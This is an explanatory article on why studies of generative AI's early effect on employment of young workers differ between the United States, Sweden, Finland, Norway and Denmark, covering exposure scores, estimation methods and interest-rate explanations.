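# Why the early effects of AI on jobs differ between countries

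## What is being compared, and what would each explanation predict?

Generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, came into wide public use in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Workers in the United States and the Nordic countries have had much the same tools since. Economists have studied the effect on employment, especially among workers aged 22 to 25, and their findings differ by country. In the United States and Sweden, employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen relative to that of other young workers. Studies in Finland and Norway found little or no sign of this pattern. The pattern exists in Denmark, but it does not come from the workplaces that promote AI.

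### How AI can lower or raise employment

Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks. They ask which tasks a machine can take over, which it makes easier, and which it creates. A customer service representative answers routine questions, looks up orders, writes notes on each call, and deals with unusual problems. Suppose a company employs ten representatives to handle 400 enquiries a day, and a chatbot starts answering half of the enquiries. Five representatives can handle the rest. Economists call this displacement.

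The chatbot also makes each enquiry cheaper to answer, so the company may offer live help to customers it used to send to a web page. If enquiries double to 800 and the chatbot still answers half, the company needs all ten representatives again. If enquiries don't increase, it still needs only five. Higher productivity can therefore raise or lower employment, depending partly on how strongly demand responds to a lower price, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the main American study.

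Chatbots also create new work, such as checking their answers and writing the guidance they draw on. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations and asked whether chatbots had brought them entirely new tasks. About 8 per cent of chatbot users reported such tasks where the employer had done nothing to promote the tools, compared with roughly 17 per cent where the employer actively promoted them. The theory does not determine how displacement, cheaper production and new tasks balance out, and the balance could easily differ between occupations, age groups and countries.

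Young workers are the obvious group to examine first. In a call centre, new recruits handle the password resets, which chatbots do best, while experienced colleagues handle the angry customers. Employers can also shrink a junior workforce without dismissing anyone, by leaving posts empty. Hernæs and Kostøl (2026) argue in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, a study of Norway, that a fall in demand for labour should appear first among new entrants, because hiring changes faster than the stock of existing staff.

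### Measuring AI without seeing who uses it

Payroll files and tax records list a worker's occupation, employer and pay, but not whether the worker has used AI. Most studies therefore use an exposure score, which rates how far AI could speed up or take over an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone in that occupation uses it.

The most common score comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They started from O*NET, a database that the United States government maintains, which breaks about a thousand occupations into some 19,000 tasks. Human raters and the AI model GPT-4 then sorted the tasks. A task counts as directly exposed if a language model alone could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. It counts as indirectly exposed if the same saving would need extra software built on top of the model. Otherwise it counts as not exposed.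 The score is

exposure = share of tasks directly exposed + 0.5 × share of tasks indirectly exposed

A customer service job might have ten tasks. The model alone can help with three of them, such as drafting a written reply or summarising a call. For another four, such as changing a booking, it also needs a link to the company's own systems. It doesn't help with the last three, such as inspecting a returned product. The four tasks that need a link count half, so the job's score is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. The score would be 0.3 if the raters ignored those four tasks and 0.7 if they counted them in full. The scores that Hernæs and Kostøl assign to Norwegian occupations range from 0 for building caretakers and 0.11 for health care assistants to 0.60 for general office clerks and 0.77 for one category of software developer.

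The score depends on how tasks are weighted. Eloundou and colleagues give an occupation's core tasks double weight in most of their occupation-level figures. Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues (2026), in *Across the Atlantic*, also compute a version that weights each task by its share of the working day. If the three directly exposed tasks in the example fill half the day and the four indirect ones another 30 per cent, the score rises from 0.5 to 0.65. The ratings also vary with the AI model that assigns them. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* compares the ratings of three leading models that applied the same rubric to the same tasks, and the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. In one of its tests, across American counties, changing the rater turned a statistically significant negative employment effect into an insignificant positive one.

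Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not distinguish a tool that helps a worker from one that replaces the worker. In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) also find that exposure alone accounts for only 14 per cent of the variation in AI adoption across occupations. Their index, which also includes workers' productivity relative to their pay and the cost of using AI, accounts for almost 60 per cent. The tasks in a job may also not be separable. Hernæs and Kostøl cite an argument by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb that automating part of a job can free the worker to do the rest better, in which case an average over tasks overstates the danger to complex jobs.

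Scores built from observed use are meant to close part of this gap. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) matched over four million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to the O*NET task list. They separated automating use, where the person hands the task over, from assisting use, where the person works through it with the model, and found that 43 per cent of use was automating and 57 per cent was assisting. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows how such data are used to label each task as automated or assisted, depending on which kind of use is more common. Handing over a request, or passing back error messages until the output works, counts as automating. Asking the model to check one's work, revising a draft together, and asking for an explanation all count as assisting. For the task of quantifying risk with statistical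 software, 57 per cent of conversations were assisting and 36 per cent automating, so the whole task is labelled as assisted and the label does not reflect the automating conversations.

Anthropic has since merged the two approaches into a measure it calls observed exposure. A task counts only if a language model could in theory speed it up and people actually use Claude for it at work. Use that automates a task gets full weight, and use that assists a worker gets half. In computing and mathematical occupations, the theoretical score covers 94 per cent of tasks, but Claude's observed use covers 33 per cent. Customer service representatives rank second on the new measure, behind computer programmers.

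Usage scores have their own bias, because one company's customers are not representative of the workforce. The scores also depend on which product those customers use. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), automating patterns dominate in 97 per cent of tasks when businesses build Claude into their own software, against 47 per cent in the chat application. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, rebuilt one usage score from ten sets of conversation data and ran the same employment regression on each. The estimated effect varied by a factor of 1.9, and consumer and business conversations with the same company's models gave estimates of opposite sign. They attribute the problem to who uses the platform. Computing and mathematical occupations produce 32 per cent of consumer conversations with Claude but make up 3.4 per cent of American employment.

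The Eloundou score barely reflects differences between countries, which is a problem when comparing them. Hernæs and Kostøl rate Norwegian office clerks using a score that Eloundou and colleagues derived from American task descriptions. If Norwegian clerks do different work from American clerks, or use AI more, the score will not show it.

For their main result, Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers about their chatbot use and their employers' policies, then linked the answers to Danish register data, the government's records of every employee. They compare people and workplaces that took up chatbots with similar ones that did not. This measures AI use more directly than scores do, but it answers a narrower question. Employers choose whether to adopt chatbots, so adopters may have differed from the rest to begin with. The comparison would also miss a fall in hiring across a whole occupation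 if AI reduced hiring equally at adopters and non-adopters.

### From headcounts to an estimate

The invented figures below show how researchers use an exposure score to estimate an effect. The example economy has two employers, a bank where most young staff hold jobs exposed to AI and a supermarket chain where most do not. Each cell gives the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in October of that year.

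| | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, exposed jobs | 76 | 80 | 75 | 68 |
| Bank, less exposed jobs | 19 | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Supermarket, exposed jobs | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| Supermarket, less exposed jobs | 76 | 80 | 86 | 92 |
| All exposed jobs | 95 | 100 | 96 | 90 |
| All less exposed jobs | 95 | 100 | 105 | 110 |
| Raw gap relative to 2022 | 0% | 0% | −9% | −18% |

Between 2022 and 2026, exposed employment fell by 10 per cent and less exposed employment rose by 10 per cent. A difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other, which gives a gap of 20 percentage points. The raw gap is the percentage by which exposed jobs fall short of the number there would be if they had grown like the others. For every 100 exposed jobs in 2022, there would be 110 in 2026, but there are 90, which is 18 per cent fewer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate their American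 figure this way, and a fall of about 11 per cent against a rise of about 10 per cent gives them a raw gap of 19 per cent.

An event study repeats the calculation for every period, as the bottom row does. It shows when the gap opened and partially checks the method. The comparison isolates the effect of AI only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without it, and in the table they did move in parallel between 2021 and 2022. In the real data, however, both the American and the Swedish researchers report that exposed and less exposed jobs were already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT.

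The within-firm estimate compares exposed jobs with other jobs inside each employer. At the bank, exposed jobs fell by 15 per cent and other jobs by 10 per cent, a gap of between 5 and 6 per cent. At the supermarket, exposed jobs grew by 10 per cent and other jobs by 15 per cent, a gap of about 4 per cent. The within-firm estimate is therefore around 5 per cent, less than a third of the raw gap calculated from the same eight cells. Most of the raw gap arose because the bank, which employs most of the exposed workers, shrank while the supermarket grew.

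Bagnoli and colleagues write this as a regression. For employer *f*, exposure group *q* and month *t*, with *y* the number of employees,

log E[*y*(*f,q,t*)] = α(*f,q*) + β(*f,t*) + γ(*q,t*)

α accounts for the employer's usual staffing of each exposure group, and β accounts for anything that affects the whole employer in a given month, such as a lost contract or a rise in interest rates. The estimate of interest is γ, the remaining change in each exposure group's staffing relative to the least exposed group and to the last month before ChatGPT.

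Which figure is better depends on why the bank shrank. If higher interest rates were the cause, the raw gap includes an effect that AI did not cause, and the within-firm estimate correctly removes it. But if the bank shrank because its customers now get their advice from a chatbot, the within-firm estimate leaves out a real effect of AI. It also misses jobs lost when whole firms close. The 19 per cent for the United States is a raw gap, while the 5.5 per cent that Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026) report for Sweden in *Same Storm, Different Boats* is a within-firm estimate, so the difference between the two numbers does not measure a difference between the two countries.

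Some researchers also subtract the same comparison for older workers, reasoning that a general slump in office work would hit both age groups. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does this with a national American survey and finds a relative shortfall of roughly an eighth for young workers in exposed jobs, even though their absolute number hardly changed. Such a gap can open because exposed jobs shrink or because other jobs grow.

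A study can also find a null result, an estimate that the researchers cannot distinguish from zero. Null results vary a good deal in how large an effect they rule out. Humlum and Vestergaard can exclude average effects on earnings and hours larger than 2 per cent, whereas Hernæs and Kostøl describe their estimate for young Norwegians as an imprecise zero, which can be compatible with a sizeable gap.

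### Four explanations and what each predicts

Institutional buffering is the idea that employment protection, collective bargaining and similar arrangements reduce or delay job losses from AI. In *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026) repeated the American analysis on Finnish population data, found no systematic displacement of young workers, and named "structural and policy factors" as the likely reason. If this explanation is right, differences between countries should remain after researchers use the same method and account for the mix of jobs and the level of AI adoption, and job losses should be smaller where protection is stricter.

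The prediction is less clear for young workers than for the workforce as a whole. Dismissal rules protect people who already have a job, and employers who cannot easily dismiss workers may respond by not hiring. Under rules such as last in, first out, recent recruits are also the first to go when employers make cuts, and Lodefalk and colleagues acknowledge that Swedish seniority rules might account for part of the pattern they find. Strict protection could thus hold up total employment and still widen the gap for 22-year-olds. Humlum and Vestergaard describe Denmark's hiring and firing costs as similar to American ones, so difficulty in dismissing people probably doesn't explain the small effects there.

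The task composition explanation is that people in different countries do different work, because the mix of occupations varies and the same occupation can involve different tasks. In Norway, the largest occupation in the most exposed fifth is policy administration, with 17 per cent of that group's workers. Software developers, who have an exposure score of 0.77, make up 4 per cent. A country whose exposed group is largely civil servants could show a small average gap even if its young programmers were doing as badly as American ones. Hernæs and Kostøl leave the public sector out of their analysis partly for this reason. If this explanation is right, the differences between countries should disappear when researchers compare workers who do the same tasks within the same occupation, such as call-centre staff who handle the same kinds of call.

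If adoption timing explains the differences, the countries without a gap are at an earlier stage of the same process. Their event-study estimates should start to fall as use spreads, and the national curves should line up when researchers plot them by years since adoption instead of by calendar date. Norway is hard to reconcile with this explanation, since a Microsoft report that Hernæs and Kostøl cite ranks it third in the world for AI use. Defenders of the timing explanation can reply that trying a chatbot is very different from reorganising a department around one. Even in the Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained staff to use them, only 28 per cent of workers used them daily. The reply is fair, but defenders need to say in advance which kind of adoption counts, because otherwise they could explain away any null result as too early.

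The remaining possible explanation is that the studies differ more than the economies do. Researchers have used different age bands, sectors, end dates and exposure scores, and some report raw gaps where others report within-firm estimates. If this explains the divergence, applying a single method everywhere should reduce it. Bagnoli and colleagues applied one method to large firms in the United States and the European Union. By October 2025, junior employees in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen behind those in the least exposed fifth by 5.3 per cent in the United States and 4.0 per cent in the EU. The similarity supports the design explanation, though the data come from online résumés, and a pooled European figure could hide differences between countries such as Finland and Sweden. The Finnish result is evidence against it, since Kauhanen and Rouvinen used the American design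 and still found no effect.

The four explanations can all be partly true, and they overlap. Institutions influence how quickly employers adopt AI and which jobs a country has. Where dismissal is expensive, a firm saves less by automating its call centre, so it may buy the software later or use it to help its existing staff. In the data this would look like slow adoption, although the cause would be the law. A researcher who compared only countries with equal adoption would then remove part of the buffering effect and underestimate how much employment protection matters.

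## What has been measured in the United States?

The American study that Finnish researchers set out to repeat, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University, uses anonymised payroll records from ADP. ADP runs the payroll for American firms that employ more than 26 million people, and it shares records from some of them with the Stanford team. The first version of the study came out in August 2025. The August 2026 version extends the data to June 2026 and reports a different kind of headline figure.

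### The payroll study

Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that a firm joining or leaving ADP is not counted as hiring or firing. The sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They rank occupations by Eloundou exposure score and split them into fifths. The largest occupations in the least exposed fifth include warehouse labourers, cleaners and home health aides, and those in the most exposed fifth include customer service representatives, accountants and software developers.

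They find no sign of job losses across the economy. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth. However, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2 per cent, while employment in every older age group rose.

Among these young workers, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The raw gap is 1 − 0.89/1.10, or about 0.19, but the age group's total employment fell by only about 2 per cent. The two most exposed fifths held about 57 per cent of the group's jobs in November 2022, so the fall there took about 6 points off total employment, and growth in the other three added back about 4.

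Moves between exposed and less exposed occupations can also inflate the gap. Suppose each group starts with 100 young workers, and five graduates who would have become junior accountants take less exposed jobs instead. The counts are now 95 and 105, a raw gap of almost 10 per cent, although nobody is out of work.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 per cent. This is evidence against a slump in banking or software as the cause, because a slump ought to hurt 40-year-olds as well as 23-year-olds.

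The gap opened through reduced hiring. Departure rates have fallen since 2022, and they fell at least as much for young workers in exposed jobs as for their peers in other jobs. A wave of dismissals would have raised departure rates. Hiring rates also fell, and they fell further for young workers in exposed jobs. Employers seem to have shrunk their junior workforce by leaving posts empty, which laws that make dismissal expensive do not directly prevent.

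The declines are largest where people use AI to do a task outright. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use conversation data from Anthropic to score each occupation on how much of its AI use automates tasks and how much assists the worker. In a regression that includes both scores and total use, an occupation one standard deviation higher on automating use had about 10 per cent less growth in young employment. With later conversation data, the figure is about 8 per cent. Assisting use made no measurable difference for young workers and was associated with growth of about 2 per cent for workers aged 41 to 49. It is hard to see why a downturn in office work alone would make the declines depend on how people use a chatbot.

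Base pay hardly changed, and its trends differ little by age or exposure to AI. However, the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

The gap also varies within the country. The shortfall for young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs, compared with the least exposed fifth, is about 25 points in the West and the Northeast, 16 in the South and 14 in the Midwest. Exposed jobs have fallen most steeply in the states where people use Claude most. Dismissal law differs much less between American regions than between the United States and Sweden, so the gap can vary considerably without large differences in employment protection.

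### Why earlier headlines said 13 and 16 per cent

The first version of the study, using data to July 2025, reported a 13 per cent relative decline, and the November 2025 version, using data to September, reported 16 per cent. Both were within-firm estimates. The 19 per cent figure is a raw gap, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer because it requires no modelling choices. The raw gap rose from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent eleven months later. The 13 and 19 per cent figures are not directly comparable because they come from different methods.

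The within-firm estimates have become weaker. Between the two versions, the Stanford group improved how it matches ADP's job codes to exposure scores and began filling in missing job titles from each worker's other records. The estimate is now 6.8 log points for the most exposed fifth and 11.3 for the next fifth (for small changes, a log point is close to one percent). Under the first version's stricter rules about which firms to include, the estimate for the most exposed fifth was 11.7 log points. The same rules applied to the current data give 5.3, which is not distinguishable from zero. The estimate for the next fifth barely changed.

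Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that this "raises legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused and how well it generalises. The American within-firm figure for the most exposed fifth is also now close to the 5.5 per cent that Lodefalk and colleagues report for Sweden.

### How the estimate shrinks

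The table shows how the Stanford estimate for workers aged 22 to 25 changes with the comparison used. All figures cover November 2022 to June 2026.

| Comparison | Shortfall in exposed jobs |
|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths against the other three, raw gap | 19% |
| Most exposed fifth against least exposed, no adjustment | 18 points |
| Adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
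| Adjusting for remote work | 15 points |
| Adjusting for the share of graduates | 9 points |
| Adjusting for all three | 8 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| Most exposed fifth against least exposed, within firms | 7 log points |

Adjusting for education makes the biggest difference. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a graduate share above 35 per cent. If something else has hurt young graduates, such as schooling lost in the pandemic, the adjustment correctly removes its effect. But AI may do best at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. In that case, a high graduate share is part of what exposes a job to AI, and the adjustment removes some of the effect the researchers want to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat 18 and 9 points as the ends of a range. They also find that the gap persists among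 occupations that employ few graduates, so a problem specific to graduates cannot explain all of it.

The groups had also diverged before ChatGPT. Exposed jobs did well in the pandemic, when office workers could work from home, and by mid-2020 had gained about 13 points on the least exposed. They have since lost about 30 points. The first 13 reversed the pandemic gain, and by November 2022 exposed jobs were roughly back to where they had been in 2018 and 2019 relative to the least exposed. They then lost another 17 points, which the end of the pandemic boom alone would not explain.

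Remote work is another possible explanation. Using online profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that it accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford ran the same specification on payroll data, the AI effect remained and the remote-work effect shrank. The Stanford group measures seniority by age rather than job title, and neither result is conclusive.

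Job titles are missing for about 30 per cent of the workers. The estimated fall in employment among young workers in the most exposed fifth is 12 per cent if the missing titles are filled in and 8 per cent if they are not.

### Checks against government data

ADP's payroll data overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey, for 2022 to 2024. Young workers in the most exposed fifth fell 13 points behind those in the least exposed fifth in the payroll data, but only 2 points behind in the survey. The 2-point gap could be due to chance.

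In professional services, information and finance, where one would expect AI to matter most, the gap is 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. The two sources differ on education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers fell 7 points behind in the payroll data but pulled 25 points ahead in the survey. Part of the difference comes from the Census Bureau's revised population weights. Without weights, the overall survey gap rises from 2 points to about 5.

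Professional services, information and finance also employ 34 per cent of the young workers in the payroll sample, compared with 22 per cent in the survey. Finnish and Danish registers cover every hospital, school and ministry. The American headline figure may differ from the Nordic ones partly because it comes from a sample with fewer such employers.

Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, uses administrative statistics from the Census Bureau that are closer to a Nordic register. They count employment, hires and departures by industry, state and age group, but not by occupation, so Tucker measures exposure by industry. In the most exposed fifth of industry-state combinations, adjusted employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Most of the fall came from reduced hiring. Hiring dropped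 immediately, and the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the workforce was by then smaller.

An immediate drop is hard to attribute to AI, because few firms could have reorganised around a chatbot within weeks. Tucker also finds some evidence that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen extend the same Census statistics to the end of 2025 and subtract the change for workers aged 35 to 44. Young workers in exposed industries fell about 16 per cent behind. Their estimate from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the American unemployment rate, is the shortfall of about an eighth already mentioned. The gap in the survey was under 2 per cent from November 2022 to June 2025 and widened between July 2025 and September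 2026. The small early gap is weak evidence that there was no effect, because the survey is so small that it would probably have missed any gap below about 11 per cent. In a typical month it includes only a few dozen software developers aged 22 to 25.

The survey result is also sensitive to weighting. It is based on national totals, so large occupations dominate. When Meng and Chen give each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, the shortfall drops to 2 per cent and is no longer distinguishable from zero. That would fit a decline confined to a few large occupations, though survey estimates for small groups are also noisy. The Census result holds up with the same equal weighting.

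They also applied the same classification of industries to earlier recessions and found that young workers in exposed industries fell about 15 per cent behind after the 2001 recession and about 18 per cent behind after the 2008–2009 recession. Generative AI cannot have caused either gap, so a gap of this size is not enough to show that AI is the cause. But after both recessions exposed industries also cut their older workers by around 7 per cent, which they did not do this time. There was also no recession after 2022, and the recent gap is well outside the range that Meng and Chen find for calm periods.

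Staff at the European Central Bank report a wider effect. In *AI and the US labour market*, Moder and Pommer (2026) sort American occupations by the risk that AI will substitute for workers, using an index that gives lower scores to jobs where AI mainly complements people. Between 2019 and 2025, employment across all ages grew about 15 percentage points less in high-risk occupations than in low-risk ones, with no significant difference in wages. They conclude that AI has already moved jobs between occupations. That conclusion is too strong because the comparison includes the whole pandemic, when the Stanford data show exposed and less exposed occupations diverging and then converging. Their finding that the gap widened faster after ChatGPT's release is stronger evidence, but they do not measure whether employers adopted AI.

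### Did interest rates cause it?

In March 2022 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, began its fastest series of interest-rate rises in forty years. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), both economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that these rises, and not AI, explain most of what the Stanford group found. Using 238 million online job advertisements, they find that advertisements for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell steeply for the rest of the year, although ChatGPT did not come out until the end of November.

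They also doubt that firms could have moved so fast. Almost half of the eventual fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not open the programming interface that firms needed until that March, and it did not release a business version of ChatGPT until August. In their view, employment kept falling after November 2022 because firms had stopped replacing people who left.

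Higher interest rates would harm AI-exposed jobs most if those jobs are concentrated in the industries most sensitive to borrowing costs. About 38 per cent of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance and professional services, compared with under 2 per cent in the least exposed fifth. Job advertisements for exposed occupations also fell further than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

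A hiring freeze that treats all ages alike will look as if it targets young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and it hires and dismisses nobody for a year, the 22-to-25 age band loses a quarter of its members, because the 25-year-olds age out and no new 22-year-olds join. The older bands stay the same size, because as many workers age into them as age out.

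This undermines the age pattern as evidence that AI is responsible, but it doesn't explain why hiring fell more in exposed occupations. A hiring freeze caused by AI would produce the same pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that firms cut hiring of young workers in exposed jobs by more than normal ageing requires. They also find a similar gap in jobs that don't need a degree, where the ageing effect should be weaker because people usually enter them before age 22.

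Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied directly in February 2026 with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, which used estimates by Zens, Böck and Zörner of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. Occupations more exposed to AI were less sensitive to rates on average, largely because construction and similar trades are very sensitive and barely exposed. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the research by Zens and colleagues for the opposite point, that rate rises hit workers with easily automated tasks hardest. Neither side can rely on this research too heavily, because Zens and colleagues estimated the effects from interest-rate changes before 2020, which worked mostly through goods industries, and did not separate young workers from old.

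The Stanford group's within-firm estimates became significant only in 2024, and the group accepts that other factors probably caused at least some of the earlier decline. This brings the two accounts closer together, with interest rates reducing hiring first and AI possibly reducing it further later. But this combined explanation relies on an earlier version of the within-firm estimate, which has since roughly halved for the most exposed fifth.

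Evidence from later in 2026 has weakened the interest-rate explanation but has not eliminated it. The raw gap kept widening to June 2026, even though rates had peaked, levelled off and come down by then. Adjusting for interest-rate sensitivity does not change the Stanford estimate. Tucker finds that highly exposed industries are no more sensitive than others to unexpected changes in monetary policy, and estimates that such changes could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in employment among young workers by mid-2025. Meng and Chen tried a similar test and could not rule out interest rates, but their measure of rate sensitivity was too weak to provide much evidence either way.

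A general reluctance to hire can outlast the rate rises that started it, so ruling out interest rates would not prove that AI is responsible. The economists Rodgers and Kassens describe a "low-hire, low-fire" economy in which firms keep their staff but take on few new people. According to the education news site Higher Ed Dive, the two economists attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills.

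Interest rates are a good explanation for the fall in hiring in 2022 and 2023, but a poor one for the widening of the gap since then. Tucker estimates that they account for at most a quarter of the gap. The American data do not yet show how much of the rest is due to AI, remote work, changes in education or other causes.

### Vacancies and layoffs

Other American studies look for effects on job advertisements and job losses, and mostly find none. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,000 workers, who on average put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20 per cent. To test whether AI had caused job losses, the study used the Eloundou score to predict how many workers in each of 85 occupation groups use AI, and compared outcomes before and after ChatGPT's release.

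A ten-point increase in predicted AI use was associated with 2.7 per cent fewer job advertisements and a 0.14-percentage-point rise in the share of workers who become unemployed each month, which is normally about 1.1 per cent. Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero. Hartley and colleagues conclude that they can rule out anything close to large-scale displacement, which seems right for the workforce as a whole.

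The estimates do not rule out effects of the size in dispute. Office clerks and health care assistants differ by about half a point on the Eloundou score, and the results are compatible with job advertisements for clerks having fallen by about an eighth relative to those for assistants. The monthly risk of unemployment could also have risen by as much as a third for every ten points of predicted use.

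Hartley and colleagues get a different result when they replace the Eloundou score with Anthropic's measure of observed use. Ten extra points of predicted use are then associated with an 11 per cent fall in job advertisements, and the result is highly significant. They discount it because pressure to cut costs may lead firms both to adopt AI and to hire less. That concern is reasonable, but it applies to every measure based on usage, including the automation scores behind the Stanford result.

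Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* describes another comparison that found no harm. The researchers compared the same industry across states, because its exposure to AI can differ between them. The oil and gas business in Texas, for example, employs more coders and marketers than the one in Oklahoma. Industries had made gains in the states where they were more exposed. Tucker also studies industries by state and finds a decline, but only for workers aged 22 to 24.

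These findings conflict less with the payroll study than they seem to. The Stanford group also finds no rise in departures and no broad loss of jobs. Layoff data cannot show the main change the group reports, because a graduate who is never hired cannot be laid off. Job advertisements come closer to showing it, but they do not record the age of the person hired, and a firm can fill a junior post with a 30-year-old. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI tools lead employers to post more vacancies with less intention of filling them. If so, the number of advertisements could hold steady while fewer young people are hired.

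## What has been measured in other countries?

Employers in Sweden, Finland and Norway report every employee to the authorities each month, so economists there can study the whole workforce, whereas the Stanford group relies on data from the clients of one payroll company. The three countries have similar institutions and records, yet their results differ, and in Norway the results also vary with the age band studied.

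### Sweden

Lodefalk and colleagues use the monthly returns from January 2019 to June 2025. They rank occupations with an index, which some of them helped develop, that matches AI systems' benchmark results to the content of each occupation. Authors, statisticians, economists and software developers score near the top, and roofers and professional athletes score near the bottom. Within each employer, they compare the most exposed quarter of occupations with the rest.

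Relative to other jobs at the same employer, and to the first half of 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs was about 1 per cent higher in early 2023 and half a per cent higher late that year. By the first half of 2024 it was 2.9 per cent lower, and a year later it was 5.5 per cent lower. Data ending in 2023 would therefore have shown almost no effect, and the average over the whole period after ChatGPT is a fall of only 1 per cent.

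By early 2025, workers aged 26 to 30 in exposed jobs had also fallen 4.9 per cent behind. The shortfall was 1.3 per cent for those in their early thirties and close to zero for those in their forties. The 26-to-30 group matters more in Sweden than in the United States because the median Swedish student graduates at 27 or 28, so many Swedes aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs are not yet graduates.

Workers over 50 in exposed jobs gained 1.3 per cent, but AI may not be the reason. They had been gaining steadily before ChatGPT, and that trend alone would have produced a gain of about 1.9 per cent by 2025. The earlier trend for the two youngest groups was slightly upward, so it cannot explain their decline.

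In an essay for the website ProMarket, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues write that the gap opened mainly through reduced hiring, as in the United States. The change in departures was about a quarter as large as the fall in hires. Some employers stopped employing young people in exposed jobs. In early 2022, employers were about 9 percentage points more likely to have no 22- to 25-year-olds in their most exposed jobs than in their other jobs. By early 2025, the difference was 13 points.

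Employment fell by an average of 1.6 per cent among young women and 0.7 per cent among young men. About two-fifths of the difference arises because more young women work in payroll, administration and customer service. The researchers are wary of interpreting the rest, because young men's employment in less exposed jobs was also shrinking, which makes the gap between men's more and less exposed jobs look smaller.

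The size of the effect is uncertain because the 5.5 per cent figure is far below the 44 per cent raw fall for this group, and because the share of workers without an occupation code rises just as the gap opens. The team also did not observe which employers used AI. It infers AI's role because the fall began when businesses were starting to adopt AI tools.

### The Swedish interest-rate test

The first Swedish rate rise came in April 2022, when the Riksbank, the country's central bank, started tightening. ChatGPT followed seven months later. If higher rates caused the fall in job advertisements, adverts for exposed occupations should have started falling behind in the spring. If AI caused it, they should have held up until the winter. Lodefalk and colleagues tested this on 4.6 million adverts from Sweden's public job site, covering January 2020 to February 2026. For each occupation and month,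 they estimate

log(adverts) = occupation effect + month effect + β₁ × (exposed, from April 2022) + β₂ × (exposed, from December 2022)

The occupation effect accounts for some jobs always having more adverts than others, and the month effect accounts for anything that affects all occupations at once. β₁ measures how far exposed occupations fell behind after the rate rise, and β₂ measures any further fall after ChatGPT's release.

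β₁ is about −12 per cent. β₂ is about −6 per cent, which the researchers cannot distinguish from zero. Adverts also fell in all four exposure groups from April 2022 onwards, including jobs that AI can barely touch. This is good evidence that something other than AI started the general slump in Swedish vacancies.

The evidence on exposed occupations is weaker because the result depends on the exposure score. When the researchers replace their own index with the Eloundou score, the estimated effect of the rate rise (β₁) shrinks to about −2 per cent, while that of ChatGPT (β₂) grows to about −9 per cent and is statistically significant. The two scores place 85 per cent of occupations in the same quarter of the exposure ranking, so reclassifying a fairly small share of occupations shifts most of the effect from the rate rise to ChatGPT. The researchers suggest that their own index also reflects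 older AI capabilities, while the Eloundou score is specific to ChatGPT-style models. With either score, both effects become too small to distinguish from zero once the researchers allow exposed occupations to follow their own trend.

The test also can't fully separate the two causes. The Riksbank raised rates from zero to 4 per cent, with the last increase in September 2023, and firms may take months to react. A delayed response to expensive borrowing would show up in β₂ and look like an effect of AI.

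Lodefalk and colleagues also tested whether occupations more exposed to AI are more sensitive to interest rates. They compared each occupation's adverts in January to March 2022 with those in May to November, after the Riksbank's first rate rise but before ChatGPT, and found that the size of the fall was unrelated to AI exposure. That fits poorly with a β₁ of −12 per cent, but the regression compares exposed occupations with their average since early 2020, so part of the 12 per cent may be a relative decline that happened before the rate rise.

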